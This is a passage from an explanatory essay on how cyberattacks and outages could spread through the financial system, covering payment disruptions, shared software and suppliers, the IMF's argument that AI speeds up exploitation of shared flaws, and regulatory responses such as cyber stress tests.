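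When the company discovered the attack, it took its systems offline to limit the damage. Its clients could still receive payments but could no longer send them in the usual way. They had to enter payments by hand on a website or telephone the Federal Reserve, which usually accepts three transactions per call. On the first day of the attack, only 74 percent of the clients sent at least one payment, compared with the 93 percent that would have done so on a normal day.

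Kotidis and Schreft compared payments by clients and non-clients to the same receiving bank on the same day. On the first day, clients sent 33 percent fewer payments than they otherwise would have, and the total value was 46 percent lower. By the last day, the shortfall in value had shrunk to 18 percent.

The clients normally sent only 0.7 percent of all Fedwire payments by value, and the attack disrupted about 0.32 percent of the total on the first day. That estimate may be a little low, because the clients' total payments were 72 percent lower in value than on the same day a week earlier, and applying that drop to their share gives about 0.5 percent. Either way, the attack barely affected the payment system as a whole.

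The clients' reserves rose by 16 percent relative to those of other banks, much as the black hole theory predicts, while some of the clients' trading partners received less money. About 60 percent of receiving banks normally got some of their incoming payments from the clients, and among these the average share was 15 percent. Each additional percentage point of that share meant a drop of about 0.7 percent in incoming payments on the first day. By that estimate, a bank with the average share received roughly a tenth less than usual.

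The receiving banks covered the shortfall in different ways depending on their size. Small banks were more likely to borrow from the Federal Reserve's discount window, its standing facility for lending to banks, especially if they had few reserves. Larger banks borrowed in the market. The very largest, which have to hold extra liquid assets, used their own reserves. Kotidis and Schreft treat the borrowing as proof that the shortage was material, because banks don't pay to borrow cash they don't need.

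Several things softened the effect:

- The manual methods preserved more than half of the clients' payments by value. Without them, the disruption would have been 0.7 percent of Fedwire payments instead of 0.32.
- The Federal Reserve kept Fedwire open into the evening. Counting only payments made in normal hours, the first-day drop in value would have been 51 percent instead of 46.
- Clients sent their largest payments first when time was short, which kept more money moving.
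- The provider restored service to over a third of its clients by the last day. This cut the disruption that day from 0.33 percent of Fedwire payments to 0.12 percent.

Kotidis and Schreft conclude that the trouble did not spread to a third group of banks. That conclusion is a bit stronger than their evidence. The receiving banks sent less than usual on the first day, and the drop narrowly missed the standard threshold for statistical significance. The evening hours seem to have helped them catch up.

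In the final version, Kotidis and Schreft (2025), in the *Journal of Finance*, add that large banks performed better. This is encouraging but doesn't show how well the same remedies would work at one of the five biggest banks, each of which sends on average about a tenth of all Fedwire payments by value, or roughly 14 times as much as all the provider's clients together. Staff at such a bank could not make that many payments by telephone, but they might manage the few largest, and that could be enough to protect other banks. Kosse and Lu, in *Transmission of cyber risk through the Canadian wholesale payment system*, find that plans for continuing to send high-value payments greatly reduce an attack's effect on the whole system.

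### ICBC and the US Treasury market

On 8 November 2023, a ransomware attack disabled the American brokerage arm of the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC), which cleared trades in US government bonds (Treasuries) for other firms. The dollar value of Treasury trades that failed, meaning one side didn't deliver or receive the bonds on time, jumped the next day.

Failed trades spread in the same way as missed payments. A dealer who has bought a bond and promised it to another buyer can't deliver it if it never arrives, and that buyer may have promised it to someone else. All of these trades can fail even though the bond exists and every buyer can pay for it, because the bond is stuck at the start of the chain.

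Press reports at the time said that the blackout also left the broker temporarily owing $9 billion to BNY, the bank that settled its trades, and that its parent in China put in capital to help repay the debt. BNY itself had run short of cash in 1985, when a software fault stopped it from sending out government bonds. It still had to pay for the bonds it received but could not deliver them to the next buyers and collect payment, so it borrowed more than $20 billion overnight from the Federal Reserve.

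In both cases, a lender was willing to provide a large sum immediately. The ICBC attack also hit only one of many firms that clear Treasury trades, so customers could use others. The IMF's 2024 chart shows another spike in failed trades in late March 2023, during the American banking turmoil, when no cyberattack was involved.

### Outages of whole payment systems

Central banks' own systems have failed too, mostly by accident. In 2020 a software error stopped every payment in TARGET2, the euro area's system for large payments, for about 11 hours, and the backup systems did not work at first. In 2021 an operational error shut down or severely limited nearly all of the Federal Reserve's payment services for three hours. Barbosa and colleagues, who describe both outages, found only one major cyberattack that had disrupted a system of this kind, in Lesotho in December 2023.

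More recent incidents have followed a similar pattern. In February 2025, a hardware fault halted the euro area's payment and securities settlement services for much of a day, delaying some wages and benefits. In mid-2025, thieves used an insider's credentials at C&M Software, which connects smaller Brazilian institutions to the central bank's payment systems. They took more than $100 million from accounts that several institutions held at the central bank. The central bank responded by ordering the company to cut off its clients' access, which interrupted payments for a while. Nothing much worse seems to have happened by June 2026, when Adrian and colleagues still used the outages of 2023 and 2025 as their examples.

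The simplest reason these incidents stayed contained is that they were short. Most payments can wait a few hours, and central banks can keep their systems open late.

A complete outage is also less dangerous in one respect than an attack on a single big bank. When the whole system stops, no bank can send or receive money, so none accumulates the others' cash. When the system restarts, each bank still has what it had before. In the earlier example, B and C would finish their payments in the evening.

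Banks also had plenty of cash, because the Federal Reserve's bond purchases after the 2008 crisis had greatly increased their reserves. Eisenbach and colleagues show that Fedwire payments fell a hundredfold relative to reserves. Before those purchases, banks often had to wait for incoming money to make payments, so a delay at one bank would have held up others within minutes. How well the system would cope today therefore depends partly on the amount of reserves central banks leave in it.

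Finally, in these cases people knew fairly soon what had gone wrong, and the records were intact. The cases therefore don't show how banks would behave if an attack corrupted the balances themselves. After such an attack, a central bank could not safely restart its system until it knew which balances were right, and extending the working day would not help.

### Effects on trading, credit and investment funds

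Traders have good reason not to make trades they can't settle. An outage at a clearing house or a large broker can therefore halt trading, or leave so few buyers that even a modest sale moves the price a lot. In January 2023 an attack on ION, whose software processes derivatives trades, forced several European and American banks and brokers to process them manually. One broker, StoneX, told customers that it could not carry out its usual checks on payments and transfers, which delayed its clearing and execution of trades. US officials saw no systemic risk from the attack.

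Prices can also swing without an outage. In January 2024, hackers took over the US Securities and Exchange Commission's social media account and falsely announced that the agency had approved a bitcoin fund. Bitcoin's price jumped and then fell back.

Investment funds are exposed to bank outages because they depend on banks to move their money. For example, a fund might owe a clearing house collateral on a losing derivatives position by nine in the morning and have the money, but be unable to send it because its custody bank is down. The clearing house is entitled to treat a missed payment as a default and close the position, which could mean a fire sale. It would presumably allow more time if it knew the reason, but that becomes harder if dozens of members are late at once and some might really be in financial trouble.

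Banks that are short of cash may put off new loans, and companies that haven't been paid may draw on their existing credit lines, which drains more cash from the banks. According to research that Kotidis and Schreft cite, bank credit lines helped companies limit the damage from the 2017 NotPetya attack. The banks could provide that credit because NotPetya had not directly affected financial firms. If an attack disabled banks and their customers at the same time, the customers would lose this support.

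The effect on credit could be much worse in some areas than in others. In simulations by Eisenbach and colleagues, an attack on one of the five biggest payment banks severely disrupts almost 10 percent of US metropolitan areas. In Ohio, the impaired banks hold 53 percent of the market on average, because banks at the centre of the payment network do much of the state's business. However, these figures measure the market share of banks with unusually low reserves, not the number of loans refused or customers turned away.

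### Foreign exchange

A foreign exchange trade involves two payments, often in different time zones, so one side may pay and the other may not. On 26 June 1974, German regulators closed Herstatt bank after it had received marks from its trading partners but before it had paid them the dollars it owed. People still call this danger Herstatt risk. CLS largely removes the risk for the trades it handles by releasing each payment only if the other has arrived.

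CLS also nets payments. The IMF says in the foreign exchange chapter of its October 2025 stability report that netting typically reduces the money banks need for settlement by about 96 percent. A bank with $100 billion of payments to make therefore needs about $4 billion. If CLS were down for long, the bank would need up to 25 times as much to settle the same trades separately. It would also have to decide whether to pay first and accept Herstatt risk, or wait and leave its trading partners short of funds.

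Many investment funds, insurers and foreign banks borrow dollars through currency swaps, in which they hand over their own currency and agree to reverse the exchange later. When dollars are scarce, swaps cost more than borrowing dollars directly, a gap known as the cross-currency basis. The IMF estimates that when this gap widens by one standard deviation, financial conditions tighten by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations over the following year. Financial conditions here include share prices and the costs of credit and funding. The estimated tightening is about half that seen in the market panic of March 2020.

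The effect varies widely around the average. It is negligible where financial institutions' assets and debts are mostly in the same currencies, but conditions tighten by as much as two standard deviations where the currency mismatch is large. Government bond yields rise more where public debt is high.

The IMF describes foreign exchange markets as highly exposed to operational disruptions such as cyber incidents, but its estimates are based on sudden changes in the demand for dollars, not on outages. They show how stress in the currency market reaches borrowers once it has begun. A delay of a few hours at CLS would probably not widen the gap for long enough to matter, but a failure lasting several days might if banks also hoarded dollars.

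## Shared technology, AI and the failure of many institutions at once

In most of the payment failures described so far, one institution stopped and others suffered because its money or bonds didn't reach them. Banks can also fail at the same time, without one causing another's failure, if they all rely on something that breaks. The May 2026 post focuses on these correlated failures.

### Thirty banks and one flaw

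Suppose 30 banks each have a 1 percent chance of a severe cyber incident in any year. (That is probably too high, because Barbosa and colleagues put the average firm's yearly chance of any recorded incident at 1.2 percent, and most incidents are minor.) If the incidents are independent, five or more of the banks will have one in the same year about once in 86,000 years.

Now suppose all 30 banks run the same program, and each year there is a 1 percent chance that attackers exploit a flaw in it at every bank at once. All 30 then have an incident together about once in 100 years. Each bank's risk is still 1 percent a year, and the expected number of incidents across the group is still 0.3 a year.

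| Source of the risk | Expected incidents a year | Five or more banks in the same year |
|---|---|---|
| Each bank has its own 1% risk | 0.3 | Once in 86,000 years |
| Each bank has its own 2% risk | 0.6 | Once in 3,300 years |
| Each bank has its own 0.9% risk, plus a 0.1% risk common to all | 0.3 | Once in 1,000 years |
| One 1% risk common to all | 0.3 | Once in 100 years |

Real banks share some but not all of their risk. If they share even a tenth of it, mass incidents become 86 times as frequent as with no sharing. Doubling the number of unrelated attacks has a smaller effect. If AI only led to more attacks on separate banks, a mass failure would stay very unlikely, so the IMF's case depends on AI making shared flaws more dangerous.

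Correlated risk is also hard to notice in advance. At least one bank has an incident in 26 years out of 100 when the 30 risks are independent, but in only 1 year out of 100 when they come from a single shared flaw. The absence of a systemic cyber incident so far is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

The number of banks in trouble at once matters because most remedies depend on other banks being healthy. A single bank in trouble can borrow from its competitors, and its customers can use those banks instead. Thirty banks in trouble would be competing for the same lenders, the same buyers for their securities and the same few specialists who rebuild damaged systems.

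### How much technology financial firms share

Barbosa and colleagues found that more than half of the IT providers to global systemically important banks (G-SIBs) serve at least two of these banks. G-SIBs are the roughly 30 banks whose failure would endanger the world financial system. The comparable share is about 20 percent for IT providers to major insurers and 25 percent for those to major asset managers.

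These percentages count all suppliers equally, so a company that hosts a bank's payment system has the same weight as one that provides its meeting-room software. The data are from June 2023, rely on public information and may be incomplete. They show that sharing suppliers is common, but not how many banks would stop working if a particular supplier failed.

Adrian and colleagues treat dependence on the same supplier and use of the same software as separate problems. If a cloud provider fails, its clients lose service at once and can do little until it recovers. Attackers who find a flaw in a program that banks run on their own copies still have to break into each bank, and each bank can protect itself by installing the fix.

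Sharing also has benefits. Barbosa and colleagues find that the IT providers of large financial firms generally have cybersecurity ratings as high as the firms' own, so a small bank that moves its systems to such a provider may well become safer. Suppose the move cuts each of the 30 banks' yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.2 percent, but makes that risk common to all of them. The expected number of incidents falls by four-fifths, so the move is sensible for each bank. But all 30 banks now fail together about once in 500 years, whereas before, five or more would have failed in the same year only about once in 86,000 years.

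### Shared suppliers that have failed

In late 2023 a ransomware attack on Trellance, a cloud provider, caused outages at 60 American credit unions (member-owned banks), about 1.3 percent of the roughly 4,600 in the country. Barbosa and colleagues mention it as an example of trouble spreading from one IT company to many financial firms. The attack showed that a single incident can disrupt dozens of institutions, but it was too small to show how depositors or markets would react if the institutions were large.

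NotPetya, malware that attackers hid in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program in 2017, spread further. Companies routinely installed the update, and the malware then moved through their networks to offices in other countries. Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2023), whose study Barbosa and colleagues cite, found that the affected companies' customers also lost profits, even though their own computers worked, and that they lost more if they had few other suppliers to turn to. An attack on a company outside finance can therefore leave many bank borrowers and depositors short of cash at the same time.

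An attack that exposes many organizations doesn't always damage many of them. In 2020 attackers tampered with an update from SolarWinds, a maker of network management software, which gave them a possible way into thousands of its customers. They were spies seeking information, and they pursued only a small fraction of those customers. Attackers who wanted to cause disruption might have used the same access very differently.

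Shared technology can disrupt many institutions at once even without an attacker. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, including machines at banks. The software was on so many computers because it was good at protecting them.

Banks also share infrastructure with the rest of the economy. Two banks with different software may still depend on the same electricity grid and telephone company. In July 2022 a failed maintenance update at Rogers, a Canadian telecommunications company, cut off debit card payments across the country for hours. Banks have generators and backup data centers, but a shop without a connection still can't take cards. Barbosa and colleagues add that a severe attack on a power grid could cause credit losses for banks, because companies that can't operate may be unable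 to repay their loans.

### The IMF's argument about AI

Technology was already widely shared before 2026. In their June paper, Adrian and colleagues argue that AI raises the danger less by creating new kinds of attack than by increasing the speed and scale of familiar ones. Their argument, and that of the May post, has four steps:

1. AI finds flaws in software faster and more cheaply than people can.
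2. Attackers exploit those flaws before anyone has repaired them.
3. Many financial institutions use the same flawed software or suppliers.
4. Attackers can therefore hit many institutions at the same time.

There is plenty of evidence that AI finds software flaws faster. Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026) count the critical flaws that researchers add to the main American database in *A Mythos moment?*, a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements. The average was about seven a day from 2018 to 2021, ten a day from 2022 to 2025 and almost 20 a day after 1 April 2026. The last figure covers only seven weeks, and the software industry has grown, so AI can't explain all of the increase. But monthly security fixes to the Firefox browser also rose sixfold after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and it is hard to think of another explanation for such a sudden jump.

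The number of reported flaws is an ambiguous measure of risk, though, because researchers usually report a flaw so that somebody can fix it. A doubling of reports may mean that software is becoming more dangerous or that it is becoming safer faster than before, depending on whether attackers find each flaw before it is fixed.

### Do attackers outrun repairs?

In October, Vamvakidis and Wu wrote that in more than 70 percent of the cases reported so far in 2026, software makers had almost no time to fix a flaw before attackers exploited it. That is more than double the share in 2021, when makers typically had close to 300 days.

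A similar chart in Adrian and colleagues' June paper defines the measure more carefully: of the flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, it gives the share exploited on or before the day the flaw became public. Attackers never use most flaws, and the measure excludes those, so the figure doesn't mean that attackers immediately exploit 70 percent of all flaws.

As a result, the share can rise while security improves. Suppose attackers exploit 100 flaws in a year, 30 of them by the day of disclosure and 70 later. Then defenders get better at installing fixes and prevent 60 of the 70 later cases. Attackers now exploit 40 flaws instead of 100, but still exploit 30 of them by the day of disclosure, so the share rises from 30 to 75 percent.

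Recent years may also look worse than they are. If the data group flaws by year of disclosure, the 2026 figures are missing the flaws that will be exploited slowly, since a flaw disclosed in March 2026 can't yet have taken 300 days to exploit. The 2021 figures already include such cases. Neither problem is likely to account for the whole change, because the trend has run for years, but the 70 percent figure exaggerates the change by an unknown amount.

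Other evidence supports the IMF more directly. *Open-weight models*, a collection of results from the AI research group Epoch AI, includes an October 2026 test of Firefox fixes that were visible in the browser's public code but hadn't yet reached users. An AI model that anyone can download turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. A published fix can therefore help attackers until users install it.

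Banks may take longer than most firms to install a patch. The European Union's systemic risk board, in ESRB (2026), notes that financial firms have to follow set procedures for testing and approving changes to their systems, which can delay a fix. But a bank that had tested the faulty CrowdStrike update on a few machines first would have avoided a wider outage. Faster patching lowers the risk of an attack but raises the risk of an outage caused by the patch itself, and if all banks quickly install the same bad update, their systems will fail at about the same time.

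### From shared exposure to shared failure

Even when many banks share a flaw, attackers still have to get into each bank, reach important systems and do serious damage before the bank repairs the flaw or disconnects. This is the least complete part of the argument, because neither the May post nor the June paper estimates how often attackers would succeed at each stage.

AI removes one obstacle to exploiting a shared flaw at many institutions at once. Attacks used to require skilled labor, so a gang that found a way into 30 banks might have had the staff to exploit it at only two or three. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that a complete simulated attack with Mythos Preview costs $5,000 to $10,000. Other leading models cost about a fifth as much, and the cheapest cost $50 to $100. At these prices, attempts on all 30 banks would cost at most $300,000.

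Those estimates are for the cost of an attempt. They build on tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), whose simulated networks lack the active defenders and alarms of a well-protected company. The tests show what AI can do against a weak network, and large banks are better defended.

The danger is somewhat lower because criminals who live off ransoms have little to gain from a banking crisis. Many would prefer to attack banks one by one without attracting a government's full attention. But a state at war might want such a crisis, and an attack can spread far beyond its intended target, as NotPetya did.

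The damage from a break-in depends on how far the intruder can spread. Adrian and colleagues call the greatest damage a breach could cause its "blast radius". If one stolen password opens every system in a bank, the blast radius is the whole bank, but dividing the network into sealed sections prevents an intruder in the marketing department from reaching the payment systems.

Containing intruders also makes it less likely that many banks will suffer severe incidents at once. Suppose the shared flaw lets attackers into all 30 banks once in 100 years, but each bank has a 90 percent chance of containing the intruder before serious damage, independently of the others. Five or more banks would then suffer severe incidents at the same time about once in 570 years. The benefit shrinks if the banks all rely on the same security product to contain intruders, because it may fail at all of them together.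 A bank's internal barriers also offer no protection when an outside supplier fails, as happened at Trellance.

Intruders now take 29 minutes on average to move from the first computer they enter to another, according to CrowdStrike figures that Adrian and colleagues cite. A security team that takes a few hours to respond to an alert will often be too late to stop the intrusion from spreading.

### How long restricted access protects banks

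Of the two protections that the IMF expected to erode quickly, restricted access to the strongest AI models is the easier to check.

It works only until somebody releases an equally capable open-weight model, which anyone can download. Developers can watch for misuse of a model on their own servers and ban users, but they can do neither once people have downloaded a model. Those people can also remove much of its training to refuse harmful requests.

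Estimates of the delay agree fairly well:

- AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, puts open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.
- Epoch AI estimated the gap at six to seven months on 16 October, based on GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

If the lag stays at six to seven months, an open-weight model should match Mythos Preview, from early April, by October or early November. AISI cautioned that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were unusually large advances, so past lags might not predict when open-weight models would match them. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, also judged GLM-5.3's predecessor significantly less capable in cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models.

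GLM-5.3 has closed part of that gap. It scored 84.5 percent on a test of finding flaws, slightly above the 83.8 percent scored by Mythos 5, a successor to Mythos Preview, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. On a test of turning flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent and Mythos 5 scored 78.0 percent. This is mildly good news for defenders, who have to find a flaw to fix it but don't need a working attack.

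Z.ai also tried restricting access, at first giving GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August. By mid-October, Epoch AI ranked it the best open-weight model for cybersecurity. Axios also described an automated attack on Taiwan's government that used open-source AI agents, so attackers are already acting without the very best models.

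The IMF was right that this protection would not last. In June, Uren (2026) went further in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, arguing that progress in open-weight models had made the question of restricting access irrelevant. That seems too strong, because half a year is long enough to find and fix many flaws if the people responsible for the software have access to the best models and use the time. A bank would need longer, though, to replace an old computer system.

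### How well closed software protects banks

The other protection the IMF cites, closed financial software, is harder to measure. Attackers usually can't read the code of a bank's ledger or a clearing house's settlement system, so flaws are harder to find. Adrian and colleagues say that AI is less effective against systems like these, which are built for a single purpose or client, but elsewhere they say that it can find flaws in old and specialized code written in languages that few human attackers know. Both claims can be true, because AI may help a lot once an attacker has the code but much less when the attacker has to probe a system from outside.

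However, a vendor may sell the same closed program to hundreds of banks, and a flaw in it is then as widely shared as one in open-source code. Only software that a bank has written for itself reduces correlation.

Even that software runs on ordinary operating systems, and staff use it through ordinary browsers. An intruder who takes over an employee's computer can often send instructions to the ledger without finding any flaw in it. The hackers in the Bangladesh theft used stolen credentials. The IMF's second protection therefore covers the most important systems but not the computers and credentials that staff use to reach them.

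Old closed software can also be slow to repair. Adrian and colleagues warn that banks in poorer countries often rely on small vendors for specialized programs, and these vendors take longer to issue fixes. In May, Digital Watch's *Financial institutions increase cyber defences following AI security findings* reported that banks in the United States, Europe and Japan were reviewing their older systems after AI tools had found new flaws.

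The owner of closed software can give an AI model the complete code, while an attacker has to work without it. The IMF doesn't discuss this advantage, which open-source software doesn't offer because attackers can read the code too.

### What defenders gain from AI

Adrian and colleagues list many defensive uses of AI, including spotting unusual network behavior, catching payment fraud and deciding which systems to restore first. Finding software flaws is the most important use for reducing correlated failure, because one repair to a shared program protects everyone who installs it. Z.ai has published a list of 2,436 flaws that its model found in 269 open-source projects. If the maintainers fix them, every bank that uses those projects benefits without doing any of the work.

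Sharing therefore helps defenders as well as attackers. It also gives each bank a reason to leave the search for flaws to others. If a hidden flaw costs each of 30 banks an expected $1 million, and finding it costs $5 million, no bank would pay for the search alone, even though it would save the group $30 million. Aldasoro and colleagues use this kind of reasoning to argue that firms will invest too little in finding and disclosing flaws when many share the same code or supplier.

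They also think the costs favor attackers, because a defender has to protect every system all the time, while an attacker needs only one way in. This is true of keeping intruders out, but once an intruder is inside, one mistake can set off an alarm and end the attack. So it is hard to say in general which side AI helps more, and the Financial Stability Institute's paper in September described major gains for both.

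The balance may also shift over time, because old programs contain a limited number of serious flaws and AI models may eventually find most of them. Aldasoro and colleagues call it an open question whether Firefox's fixes will continue at the new rate or fall as the flaws run out. If they do run out, the next few years will be the most dangerous, with thousands of newly discovered flaws and too few people to repair them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* reports that Andrew Bailey told financial firms to expect more flaws and faster patching, and warned of new problems if their testing and recovery procedures can't keep up.

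### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70 percent of websites, came close to a full test of the IMF's argument. The flaws, known as PHP2Shell, allowed an attacker to run code on a web server without logging in. Security researchers had reported them after audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026), so this was also a case of AI finding weaknesses that a huge number of organizations shared.

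Amazon detected an attempt to exploit the flaws on 17 October, but PHP's developers did not release fixes until 21 October (Tsai, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). Soon afterwards, Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reported "mass activity" and noted that many servers still ran outdated versions of PHP.

Most of that activity seems to have failed. Red Code's *PHP2Shell security flaws now sucessfully exploited in the wild* (2026) reports that the first confirmed success, on or shortly before 26 October, was against a server that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable to observe attacks. Around the same time, SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported no mass exploitation. That was only days after the fixes came out, and intruders who want to steal data often stay hidden for months, so the final count of victims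 could be higher.

PHP2Shell therefore fits the first three steps of the IMF's argument, but the mass damage had not followed by late October, probably partly because people reacted quickly. The developers announced in advance when the fixes would arrive, which gave administrators time to prepare. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). A reliable attack may also have been harder to make than people feared.

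A less famous flaw had a worse outcome three months earlier. WordPress, a program for running websites that is written in PHP, released a security fix on 17 July. The security company ELLIO recorded the first probe on its decoy servers the next morning. ELLIO's *wp2shell in the Wild* describes more than 11,500 sessions on 700 decoys, including attempts to copy databases and create administrator accounts, and calls this mass exploitation within 48 hours. Decoys record attempts but can't show how many real websites were compromised, so the contrast with PHP2Shell may be smaller than the headlines suggest.

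Neither case caused any reported trouble for bank funding. IT Finanzmagazin warned in *PHP2Shell-Sicherheitslücken bedrohen weiterhin auch Banken und Finanzdienstleister* (2026) that PHP2Shell threatened financial firms, but PHP mostly runs websites, and banks seldom use it for ledgers or large payments. If a comparable flaw appeared in the software behind online banking, banks could stay online and risk an attack, or shut down together for an afternoon while they installed the fix. Shutting down would be safer for each bank's records, but it would lock out depositors at many banks at once, and few depositors could tell whether attackers or the banks' own staff had closed the service.

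## Which measures would break the links

A bank that closes its online service for an afternoon to install a security fix loses business and angers customers. Other banks share the benefit of the fix, because an attack on that bank could have stopped the payments it owes them. For this reason, the IMF expects banks to spend too little on cybersecurity and concludes that governments may have to intervene.

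### Why a bank's own interest is not enough

Suppose a bank expects one serious outage every 50 years. The outage would cost the bank $100 million and cost other banks and companies $900 million. A backup system that prevented it would save the bank an average of $2 million a year, and save everyone, including the bank, a total of $20 million a year. If the system costs $5 million a year, the bank loses money by buying it, even though the total savings are four times the price.

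Barbosa and colleagues add that firms may underestimate the danger in software they share with others and have too little incentive to monitor their suppliers. When a firm doesn't disclose an incident, others with the same weakness don't hear about it.

Banks still have strong reasons to protect themselves. JPMorgan Chase spends $15 billion a year on technology and employs 62,000 technologists, many of whom work on cybersecurity. Barbosa and colleagues allow that banks' defenses may have been adequate for past threats, since no attack has yet been systemic, but they worry that the threat has grown.

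A regulator can require the backup system, but it first has to know that an outage would cost others about $900 million, and nobody has good estimates of such costs. Regulators may therefore require some expensive safeguards that achieve little.

### Containing intruders and overseeing suppliers

Correlated failure is the hardest link for a single bank to break because the flaw is in someone else's product, but the bank can still limit the damage. Adrian and colleagues argue that banks can no longer rely on keeping attackers out and should also contain those who get in.

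They recommend both dividing networks into sealed sections and adopting "zero trust", in which a system checks every request, including those from inside the bank's own network. Banks need both because most of the attacks that CrowdStrike detected used no malicious software, and the intruders moved along authorized routes. Separating the marketing department's network from the payment systems won't stop an intruder who has a valid login for both.

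Adrian and colleagues call these controls costly and difficult to introduce, but don't estimate the cost. Much of the difficulty probably comes from undocumented connections in old systems, since cutting one could cause an outage.

The best evidence that common security rules work comes from SWIFT, the bank messaging network. After the Bangladesh theft in 2016, SWIFT gave its users a list of security controls. The 2024 version has 32, of which 25 are mandatory. Barbosa and colleagues report that attacks through SWIFT have been less successful since 2019, which suggests the controls helped. Even before then there were only a handful a year, so the improvement could be partly luck. SWIFT also has unusual power over its users, because few banks can make international payments without it.

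Cloud and software companies are harder to control. A small bank can't inspect a large cloud provider or negotiate much with it, so supervisors would have to do both on behalf of all banks. Adrian (2026), in *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change*, asks authorities to map which firms depend on which AI-related services, set minimum standards for key providers and plan for outages that hit many firms at once. A good map would show which supplier's failure would stop the most banks. That would also be useful to an attacker, so authorities would have to guard the map.

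Minimum standards could make concentration worse. If only the three largest providers can afford to meet them, more banks will end up relying on the same three. Adrian warns against policies that favor a small set of approved AI providers. Supervisors could also watch the wrong companies, since the OECD finds that attackers increasingly get in through smaller suppliers.

### Restoring payments after an attack

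When a bank stays offline for days, other banks run short of cash, so faster recovery would break this link directly. In August 2026 Andrew Bailey, the chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), asked financial firms to be able to rebuild critical systems and data from "bare metal", according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Risks arising from frontier AI models* (2026). This means starting with blank machines and reusing nothing that an attacker might have altered.

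A bank can't use a rebuilt system without a clean copy of its account records. American banks have an industry scheme for storing backup data, Sheltered Harbor, which covered about 70 percent of deposit accounts in 2019, according to Duffie and Younger. Spare machines and backup copies are expensive to keep, and recovery drills are expensive to run because staff must avoid disturbing the live systems.

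An intruder who has been inside a bank's systems for a long time could defeat these measures, because the backups may be corrupt too. Money and Banking's *Cyber risk, financial stability and the payments system* cites data from 2019 in which one-fifth of attacks went undetected for 300 days or more. Most of those intruders were probably stealing information rather than changing balances. But a bank that finds an intruder has to work out how far back it can trust its records, and other banks may not want to reconnect to it until it has.

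### What a cyber stress test measures

Supervisors can check recovery plans with a cyber stress test. Despite its name, it has little in common with bank capital stress tests. It also differs from a penetration test such as the Bank of England's CBEST, in which testers imitate real attackers to find weaknesses.

| Exercise | What it assumes | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Penetration test | Defenses are working normally | Whether attackers can get in, and how far |
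| Cyber stress test | Attackers have already succeeded | How the bank keeps services going and restores its systems |
| Capital stress test | A severe recession or market fall | How much capital the bank has left |

A bank can be strong in one area and weak in another. For example, a bank with twice the minimum capital ratio could still need two weeks to restore its ledger after a cyber incident.

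The European Central Bank tested 109 banks in 2024 using a scenario in which all preventive measures had failed and a cyberattack had badly damaged the databases of each bank's core systems. Every bank answered a questionnaire and submitted documents, but only 28 had to carry out a real recovery of their IT systems and receive a visit from supervisors. ECB (2024) reports that banks had response and recovery plans, with room for improvement. It wants banks to meet their own recovery targets, properly assess their dependence on outside suppliers and adequately estimate the losses from an attack.

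That is a fairly mild verdict. The announcement doesn't give the number of banks that recovered on time, and the evidence is much better for the 28 than for the other 81, which only had to describe what they would do. Supervisors use the results in their yearly review of each bank, but the test does not change the extra capital they advise banks to hold.

The Bank of England's tests focus more on the rest of the financial system. In the 2022 test, the Bank examined how quickly firms could identify a disruption, and what would happen to financial stability if they couldn't recover in time from an attack that compromised their data. Regulation Tomorrow lists timely and coordinated decisions across the industry among the test's main lessons.

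The 2024 test concerned an attack on transaction settlement. The Bank of England's *Thematic findings 2024 cyber stress test* explains that the test was voluntary and exploratory, so firms could not fail it. Participants worked through a suspected attack, a confirmed attack and a longer one.

Some firms in the 2024 Cyber Stress Test chose to process no transactions during the disruption. Regulation Tomorrow's *Thematic findings from the 2024 Cyber Stress Test* (2025) gives two reasons. Firms thought partial processing would make it harder to reconcile their records afterwards, and some believed that rules on treating customers fairly prevented them from prioritizing some payments over others. The Financial Conduct Authority, which enforces those rules, replied that prioritizing payments that matter for financial stability is unlikely to break them, and that rigidly processing payments in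 the order they arrived is more likely to do so.

This discovery was valuable. In the real attack on a company that sent Fedwire payments for American banks, the banks limited the damage by sending their largest payments first. British firms might have refused to do the same because they had misunderstood a rule.

The test also showed that disconnection is a problem, because other firms want to cut their links to an attacked bank to stop the attack spreading, but doing so also stops the bank's payments. The Bank of England suggests that firms explore whether they could keep a reduced connection open. Wiles adds in *BoE sets out thematic findings from 2024 Cyber Stress Test* that some participants had not tested all the available ways to process payments without their usual systems. Service providers also needed to know more about their customers' funding, since a long outage could leave those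 customers short of cash.

Neither the ECB's exercise nor the Bank of England's shows how depositors would behave. Adrian and colleagues want future exercises to add funding stress and fire sales to the outage. Duffie and Younger proposed something similar in 2019, and suggested including money market funds because depositors might move their money there. They concede that past events offer little guidance on which scenarios to test. The assumed withdrawals would therefore be guesses, but bankers would at least learn whom they need to contact in a crisis.

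### Liquidity planning and central bank loans

A bank can prepare for a cyber run by holding more liquid assets, but this is expensive. If the hypothetical bank with $100 billion of assets moves $10 billion from loans into securities that earn two percentage points less, it gives up $200 million a year, a fifth of its profit. Arranging in advance to borrow from the central bank against its existing loans is cheaper. Barbosa and colleagues advise central banks to include cyber risk in their contingency plans for such lending.

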